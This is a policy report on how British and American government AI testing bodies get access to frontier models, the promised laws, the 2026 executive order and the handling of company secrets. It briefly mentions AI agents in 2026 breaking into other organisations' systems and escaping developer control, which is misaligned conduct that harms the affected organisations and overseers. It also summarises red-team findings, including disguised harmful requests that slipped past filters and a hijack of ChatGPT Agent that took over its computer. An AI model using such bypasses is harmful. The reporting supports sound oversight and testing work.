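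Some judgements are difficult for a company to make alone, such as whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help an attacker, which may depend on knowledge of weapons that governments keep secret. The institute has links to security and defence bodies that no private evaluator can easily offer. Its hundred or so employees include people from the intelligence agencies, and in 2024 its advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. In February 2025 the government added work with the Home Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the armed forces' research organisation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

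The AI Security Institute also has computing resources that few testers can afford. Its website has advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Computing power is useful for developing attacks and experimenting on downloadable models, but testers still need permission to use a closed model because it runs on the developer's servers. The institute also claimed "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so at least some developers must have shared information as well as models.

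Companies may value the institute's discretion as much as its skill. The institute does not issue safety certificates or endorse models, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. A developer therefore cannot advertise a pass, but it also does not risk a public fail. The institute also withholds some results because they contain sensitive material. Viscount Camrose, then a minister, told the House of Lords that the institute would publish findings where appropriate, after considering proprietary and national security information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

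This discretion makes the institute's record hard to check. A developer can cooperate or refuse without the public knowing, which is partly why MPs had to rely on press reports in 2024. Ministers also have an interest in describing access as generously as possible. The best public evidence is the tests that the institute or a developer has published, and these show cooperation more readily than refusals.

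The institute can also save companies some effort. In 2024 it proposed a network of state testing bodies that would divide the work and make it simpler for developers to deal with many countries. Its testing software, Inspect, is free to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. The institute also announced an office in San Francisco, close to many of the companies and to the engineers it wanted to hire.

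Alongside the access agreements, the government has signed broader memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It announced the Anthropic memorandum in February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, and presented the agreement as a way to use AI to help the economy grow. The memoranda are statements of intent that either side can abandon without legal penalty. They don't guarantee the institute access to a model, but they give each company a wider relationship with the British state and a reason not to damage it by refusing a test.

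The same relationship gives ministers a reason not to press too hard. Computing's *Kicking the can* reports that journalists remarked on how often Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met technology executives. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected when Anthropic hired Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her complaint was about ARIA, not the testing agreements, but it shows that Britain conducts those agreements within a small circle of people.

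### Does it help not to be a regulator?

The institute's lack of legal powers may be an advantage, because a regulator can use test results against a company. On this view, if a law gave the institute powers, developers might send lawyers to meetings instead of the engineers they send now.

The record gives this view some support. The institute had done one early test by May 2024, and it later received Mythos before any other government body outside the United States. Parliament passed no access law in between. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants compulsory arrangements, but even it seems to accept the point about trust, because the regulator it proposes would be separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Companies might still hesitate to cooperate if the institute passed its findings to that regulator.

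But the improvement happened under the prospect of legislation. From the summer of 2024 the government was promising a law on frontier models, so developers had good reason to think that voluntary testing might soon become compulsory. A company that expects a law has an incentive to cooperate early, either to influence the rules or to show that they are unnecessary. Narayan used that incentive in August 2026, when he said that Britain could legislate if voluntary safety measures proved inadequate. This record cannot show how developers would have behaved without that prospect.

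Officials did not see the lack of powers as an advantage either. In November 2024 the institute wanted to test models from more companies, and Hersey reported that the promised legislation would make this easier. A voluntary scheme works best with developers who already want outside testing. It is least effective with companies that would rather not be tested, and the public may need testing most in those cases.

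Goodwill can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted after the 17-day interruption that followed the White House's request in September 2026. Ministers worked for weeks to restore access, in talks that Narayan said ran from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He was confident of the result but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

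The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap may be the most serious, because even if an institute had perfect access and reported a dangerous flaw, the company could still release the model.

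A British access law would not have settled the dispute of September 2026, however, because the developers were American and their own government had made the request. A law would have given them a reason to refuse the White House, but they could also have complied with both governments by delaying or cancelling their British launches. The strength of Britain's threat to keep a model off its market depends on how much the companies want to sell there. The case for legal powers is stronger for early 2024, when companies were slow to give access and no foreign government was obstructing it.

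### The law that ministers promised

British politicians have used "statutory footing" to mean two things. It can mean establishing the institute by an Act of Parliament, so that a minister could not close it or change its purpose at will, or giving the institute or another body the power to compel developers to submit models. The government's reply of January 2025 was closer to the first meaning. The government said, as quoted by Wiggin, that legislation would strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". Jackson described the planned bill in the second sense, as a way to make companies keep their testing promises.

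Labour's plans were firm at first. The King's Speech of 2024, which sets out the government's programme, included binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In November Kyle said he would legislate within a year. In January 2025 ministers agreed with the science committee that AI needed its own law and said they would soon publish proposals for consultation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). On 3 February a minister told Parliament that the law would build on the Seoul commitments and strengthen the institute, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

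Within weeks the bill had been delayed. Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish it before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation. Another report described the bill as "properly in the background". Onwurah asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether criticism of Europe's approach by Vice-President J.D. Vance and Elon Musk explained the delay. The accounts of the government's motives come from anonymous sources, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recorded that the government still had not introduced a bill by September 2026. If the sources were right, Britain's dependence on American goodwill helped to delay a law that might have reduced that dependence.

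Pressure for a law returned in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) went further, proposing an AI Act and a statutory body that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one body could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services. That objection applies less to frontier testing, where the institute already has the specialists.

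The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed in November with the most detailed plan, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. They would face a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. The regulator could pause high-risk training and delay or forbid a release. Such a law would give the regulator the power to act on a bad test result, which the institute cannot gain through persuasion.

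Another bill before Parliament would go further than either committee but has little chance of becoming law. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who also chairs the human rights committee, introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, without government sponsorship. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security by overriding human authorities, and provide for monitoring and restricting the inputs needed to build it.

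The government's own proposal is narrower. In October 2026 Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The amendments could help with the disclosure of incidents, one of the three guarantees the committee said were missing, but as Narayan described them, they would not give anyone a right to test a model before release.

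On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how AI developers manage risks. He hopes leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. For now, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he has offered companies the institute's help in evaluating their models, and they can decline it.

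## The US agreements with developers

The American centre also relies on voluntary agreements, although most of the leading Western developers are based in the US. Being in the same country did not get it earlier access. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American centre, which did not yet have a testing agreement with Anthropic.

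### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

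Access after release is still useful. Testers can check whether the developer fixed the faults they reported before launch, and the developer can give them a version of the model without the safeguards that ordinary accounts have.

NIST described the memoranda without reproducing them, and its description left out most of what determines how good a test can be. It did not define a "major" model, so a company might treat a large update as a minor one. It gave no minimum period for testing. It did not mention the developers' own test results, information about training, or model versions that refuse fewer requests. It also mentioned no penalty for withholding a model and no duty to delay a release if the institute found a serious danger.

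FedScoop noted that the memoranda still went further than the voluntary safety commitments sixteen companies had already accepted from the Biden administration, because they allowed the government to review models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute would test the company's models "before widespread deployment", which could still allow a few customers to get a model first. Both companies supplied models within months, for the joint tests with the British in late 2024.

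### A new name and a disputed mission

The agreements outlasted the Biden administration, which made them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. That ended a federal requirement that developers report on their most powerful models, but the memoranda did not depend on it.

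When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "Safety" out of the institute's name in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the centre's main role stayed "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick's department put more emphasis on foreign models and possible backdoors in them. It also told the centre to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. These ties, like the British institute's links with security bodies, could make the centre more useful to developers.

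Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, did not want NIST to test models for safety. In July 2025 he said that Biden's team had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into a safety-testing agency, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to work out how to measure AI models and to publish standards, after which industry could run the evaluations. But the White House's AI Action Plan, published a day earlier, recommended that the centre build national-security evaluations.

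Kratsios had a point about standards, because testers lack agreed methods and NIST specialises in measurement. But the government cannot learn from a standard what a particular unreleased model can do. Companies would also have little reason to give their models to an agency that only wrote standards.

### Three more developers in May 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 made the White House much more interested in testing. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps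 up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part. The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies who give the centre feedback. A developer can therefore reach specialists across the government through one office instead of negotiating with each agency.

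NIST again did not say how long testers would have or what companies would disclose about training and internal tests. It said companies "frequently" supply models without safeguards, which means they do not always do so, and it did not name the companies that do.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, which holds only if Meta is not counted as one. Meta was not among the five participants, though in September it joined other leading developers in signing a White House accord on safety.

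The companies had practical reasons to agree. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the centre added technical, scientific and national security expertise to the company's own testing, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). Political pressure may have mattered too. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering a compulsory review of models before release. The companies had presumably started negotiating before those reports appeared, but officials had been publicly expressing concern about Mythos for weeks. As in Britain, developers had more reason to accept voluntary testing when they thought a rule might follow.

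Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with the centre despite a serious dispute with another part of the government. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 because it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and that two lawsuits were still open in May. Anthropic may have valued the testing, or it may have wanted to keep good relations with at least one federal office. Its decision suggests that developers can distinguish between civilian testers and the rest of the government.

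The May announcement of the agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, though the agreements remained. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that by 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to the centre's own site. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, that White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order.

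### What the figure of 40 covers

NIST also said in May 2026 that the centre had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Outsiders cannot confirm the total, because NIST did not list the models, the companies or the dates.

The sentence before that figure covers tests before release, assessments after release and other research, so the total is not a count of pre-deployment tests alone. It may include evaluations of foreign models that the centre downloaded without needing permission. Only a few evaluations are easy to identify from published work, including the two joint tests with the British and an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Axios mentions.

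NIST also did not explain what it counts as one evaluation. Testing one model for cyber, biological and chemical risks might count as one evaluation or three, and a second test after the developer adjusts its filters might count as another. British officials counted models rather than evaluations, with 16 in their institute's first year, so comparing the two totals cannot show which institute had more access.

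About 20 months passed between the first agreements and the May announcement. If the centre did all 40 evaluations in that time, it finished about two a month. For such a small body, that pace suggests many of the tests were short or narrow, although the centre could have run several at once.

The total is still plausible, because confidential tests leave no public record and companies have described the centre as a serious tester. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that it could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading developers, according to the Hindustan Times. The centre has evidently tested unreleased models more than once, but outsiders cannot tell how often or how thoroughly.

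### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned a ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order gives the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 days in the first version.

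Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), puts security agencies in charge. It gives the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber-attacks and to design a voluntary framework for developers. It requires them to consult the director of NIST but does not mention the testing centre.

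Under the order, the framework would let developers do the following:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber capabilities exceed a set threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
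3. The developer and the government can choose those trusted partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer that offered three days would also be consistent with it. The full 30 days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, which would just meet the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend even for minor updates. However, the period comes before the release to trusted partners, so if those partners use the model for several weeks before the public launch, the government will have seen it well before the public does.

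The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although the centre's remit includes biological and chemical risks. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, the order deals with model access and time but has little on model information. It does not mention training data, internal test results or the design of safeguards.

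Trump's order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Critics doubt that the arrangement is so relaxed in practice. The AI researcher Gary Marcus describes the framework as a way to decide which models "can be released" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). His description goes beyond the order's text, but the administration did delay GPT-5.6 that summer before approving it, and it can use export controls against a company whose model worries it. Few developers would therefore feel entirely free to release a model against its wishes.

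### A framework the public cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. An official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). More than a month later, it still had not released the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The executive order does not require the government or the companies to publish results or name participating developers.

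Officials have said little about the testing itself. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the NSA, said in August that his agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers. He did not name them or confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The agency might use a model on the company's servers, run it in an environment the government controls, or use it to test the security of classified networks.

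The NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. A separate directive in June required defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly. This may help the NSA gain access, because a developer that shares a model early might win it as a customer. It also creates a conflict of interest, since an agency that values a model's hacking skills has less reason to ask the developer to limit them.

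The White House told developers in August that models with downloadable weights would be outside the programme, ExecutiveGov reported. The framework therefore leaves out the models that developers cannot recall after release, for which early testing would be most useful.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus could learn little from them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information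 on AI Testing Framework*.

The agencies can reasonably keep their test tasks secret, because developers could train models to pass published tasks, and attackers might learn from them what the government worries about most. But the administration could still publish the rules on who decides, how long a review lasts and what happens to a company's information. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argues that secret criteria make corruption and avoidable mistakes more likely.

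The secrecy also makes errors by the NSA harder to catch. Its director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The research centres have secure facilities and do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the government.

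### The centre's money, directors and publications

The centre that had negotiated the agreements was struggling as the security agencies took on a larger role. Its budget of $10 million a year has to pay for people who can test some of the most complex software in the world. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that the centre lacked the staff and computing power of the big technology companies. She thought the May agreements might bring it more resources. If those came from the developers, though, the centre would depend even more on the companies it tests.

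The centre has no permanent legal standing either. Lawmakers had drafted bills to establish it in law, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. An administration can therefore rename the centre or change its purpose without asking Congress, as the Trump administration has done.

The centre also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, took over in April. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity for the job, but the White House forced him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, then in its dispute with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

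It is legitimate to worry about a former employee testing his old company and its rivals, although Burns had given up his financial stake. But people who understand frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them. If the White House rejects candidates for having worked there, the centre will struggle to recruit anyone developers respect.

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out the executive order. The Hindustan Times reported that the centre was still testing models internally. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. The administration finished the framework that month, but the centre had not resumed publishing by November.

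People familiar with the matter gave the Wall Street Journal a more complicated explanation. They said some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and that these officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum published at the same time mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre. These accounts come from unnamed people on one side of a dispute, but they fit the order's text, which gives the NSA the main decision.

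The halt did not necessarily reduce the centre's access, and some developers may even prefer that findings stay private. But it removed the best public evidence of what the centre's agreements produce.

### The case for and against moving closer to the White House

Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre in about April 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Kratsios, who had wanted NIST to stop testing models for safety, would then supervise some of the people doing that testing. In November two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

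Supporters of the move can point out that the centre had little influence before, notably on the Mythos decisions. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Others told AP that the centre might become more prominent and perhaps get more money. Access could also improve, because developers will be more hesitant to refuse testers who answer to the president's advisers. Britain made a similar move the same year, bringing its institute into the prime minister's office.

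Critics worry that officials will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has reported an altered finding. But the White House had removed a director and stopped the centre's publications before the latest change, so it already had considerable control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks officials should explain such decisions publicly.

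A developer in dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was, might hesitate to show its model's weaknesses to people who work for the president's advisers. An informal arrangement adds to this reluctance, because the company cannot easily tell who will see the results.

By November, the drawbacks were easier to see than the benefits. Closeness to the White House might still give the centre access to more models, but while the centre published nothing, Congress and the public would have little way of knowing what it found in them.

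### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control in a series of incidents, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

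The six signatories are not the same as the five companies with testing agreements:

| Company | Announced testing agreement with the centre | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes |
| Google | May 2026, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| xAI | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | No |
| Meta | None as of May 2026 | Yes |
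| Nvidia | None as of May 2026 | Yes |

Under the accord, each company should review its own risks, set up controls to detect problems, and then bring in outside auditors and evaluators, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The company's board of directors should review the auditors' reports. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept.

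Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a member. Trump asked the Force to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it is also responsible for implementing the accord. Those aims can conflict, for example when an auditor finds a problem that would take a company months to fix. Clayton may let the companies set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

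On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the signatories (the White House listed SpaceX where earlier reports had named xAI). According to a White House statement cited in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each company should also announce by then how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

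The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker, because an independent board committee "will aim to" meet by that date to review compliance. AP reported that the White House has not explained how it will check that the companies keep these commitments.

### Company auditors and government testers

Under the accord, a company hires its own auditor, whose report goes to the company's board. As the White House and Zuckerberg have described the accord, it doesn't require the company to share the report or the model with the government. A signatory could therefore meet every deadline without letting the centre or the NSA test anything. Meta and Nvidia could do so, since neither had announced a testing agreement by May.

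Auditors could still learn things that government testers usually do not, such as how a company uses its models during development, if the company lets them examine its internal controls. The 30 days of access under the executive order come too late to check this, because the model is nearly finished by then. But government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a commercial auditor may never see.

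Government testing could complement the testing that companies do themselves or hire outsiders to do, but the administration has not said how they fit together. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told AP that government evaluators have an "unclear mission" if companies are also encouraged to arrange their own testing. A developer that already pays an auditor may see less reason to spend staff time working with government testers, and it can decline to do so under a voluntary agreement.

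## How governments receive and protect company secrets

Classified knowledge and secure handling of secrets are separate advantages, and a government tester may have only one of them. For example, an agency that knows a great deal about nuclear weapons may still be careless with a company's documents.

### What two companies shared

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with UK AISI and the US centre. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), in May UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations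 for danger. OpenAI switched off individual protections and its system for banning accounts so that the testers could study one part at a time.

Teams from UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material get past moderation. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses in the software, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained some of its filters, but it did not claim to have fixed everything. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding an attack that worked on almost any harmful request now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably ban an ordinary attacker before they found one.

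The US centre looked for more conventional security flaws. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team understand how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that at first seemed harmless. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, the team could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre seems to have found them in an already public product, so this success probably depended less on secret access than the British one did.

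Anthropic let both bodies test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models, before and after it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it also shared the design of its safeguards, reports on them and a detailed list of prohibited requests. At critical times, the teams were in contact every day. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses, and it rebuilt the basic structure of its safeguards after one attack revealed a whole class of weaknesses. When it published the account, it was still using the results of another attack to improve its defences. Anthropic did not say which institute had found which weaknesses.

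Much of this material would be very useful to someone who wanted to misuse a model, so both companies evidently trusted the two institutes a good deal. But they also had an immediate reason to share it. OpenAI explained that the extra access let UK AISI find faults that an attacker without it would struggle to discover. Neither company reported sharing model weights or training data, which a competitor would probably want more than a list of filter rules. The two accounts therefore show that companies will share secrets with governments when doing so helps fix specific faults, but they are weaker evidence that companies would share secrets that governments want for other reasons.

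Everyone who described the work had a reason to praise it. The AI Security Institute welcomed the two accounts, and NIST (2025) credited the security improvements to its centre's work with the British institute. Neither company mentioned a leak, but a company would have little reason to publicise one.

Private testers could probably have found many of the same weaknesses with the same access. OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public for reporting faults. Developers have given METR confidential information too. Governments may be especially good at this work, but the September accounts don't show that only a government could have done it.

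### What only a government can bring

Nuclear weapon design is a better example of knowledge that private evaluators lack. American law treats most such information as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. A company therefore cannot compile its own file of weapon secrets to check a chatbot's answers against.

Anthropic asked for help from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its specialists tried to get the models to reveal information that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret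 environment. The company did not disclose what the specialists found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models revealed anything dangerous.

The work later produced a tool that Anthropic could describe in public. After a year of testing, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations into the two groups.

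When the NNSA and Anthropic then checked the classifier, the agency could not show the company everything it knew about weapons, and the company did not want to show the agency its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.

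In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which would leave only about 80 harmless ones if there were 300 in total. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09). A 3% error rate would be a serious problem in real use, where almost all conversations are harmless. When Anthropic applied the classifier to real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, and a second system that read several conversations together had to correct the mistake. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own staff, who didn't know it was running.

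Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a nuclear safety specialist, called the exercise security theatre. She argued that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A filter could still identify people who are trying to build a weapon, even if the model can't help them. But her objection raises a fair question about how much danger there was to begin with, and the best evidence is in the NNSA's classified results.

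A private evaluator could have written the prompts and built the classifier, but it would have needed government authorization to compare the model's answers with classified designs or to decide which warning signs were safe to share with a company. Private employees can get security clearances, and contractors run several of the American nuclear laboratories, but the government grants the clearances and controls the information.

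The government's advantage is smaller in fields where more of the knowledge is public. In 2026 the US centre and Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, produced a test of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Scale also ran the test on about 30 models. The partners kept the questions secret, so even a test built on public science depends on some confidentiality.

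### When someone asks for the documents

Suppose a developer gives a government a document explaining how its filters work, and a journalist requests it under a freedom-of-information law. American, British and European officials would all have grounds to refuse, but they would apply different rules.

An American agency could withhold a developer's secrets under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The filter document should qualify easily. If the agency considered releasing it anyway, it would generally have to warn the developer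 and hear its objections, and the developer could sue to block the release. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses such information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

Exemption 4 is less reliable for a test report that the agency writes itself, because nobody outside the government supplied the findings. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, can protect such findings. The law on these agreements forbids the laboratory to disclose the partner's trade secrets. It also lets the laboratory keep the results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, if they would have been protected had the partner supplied them.

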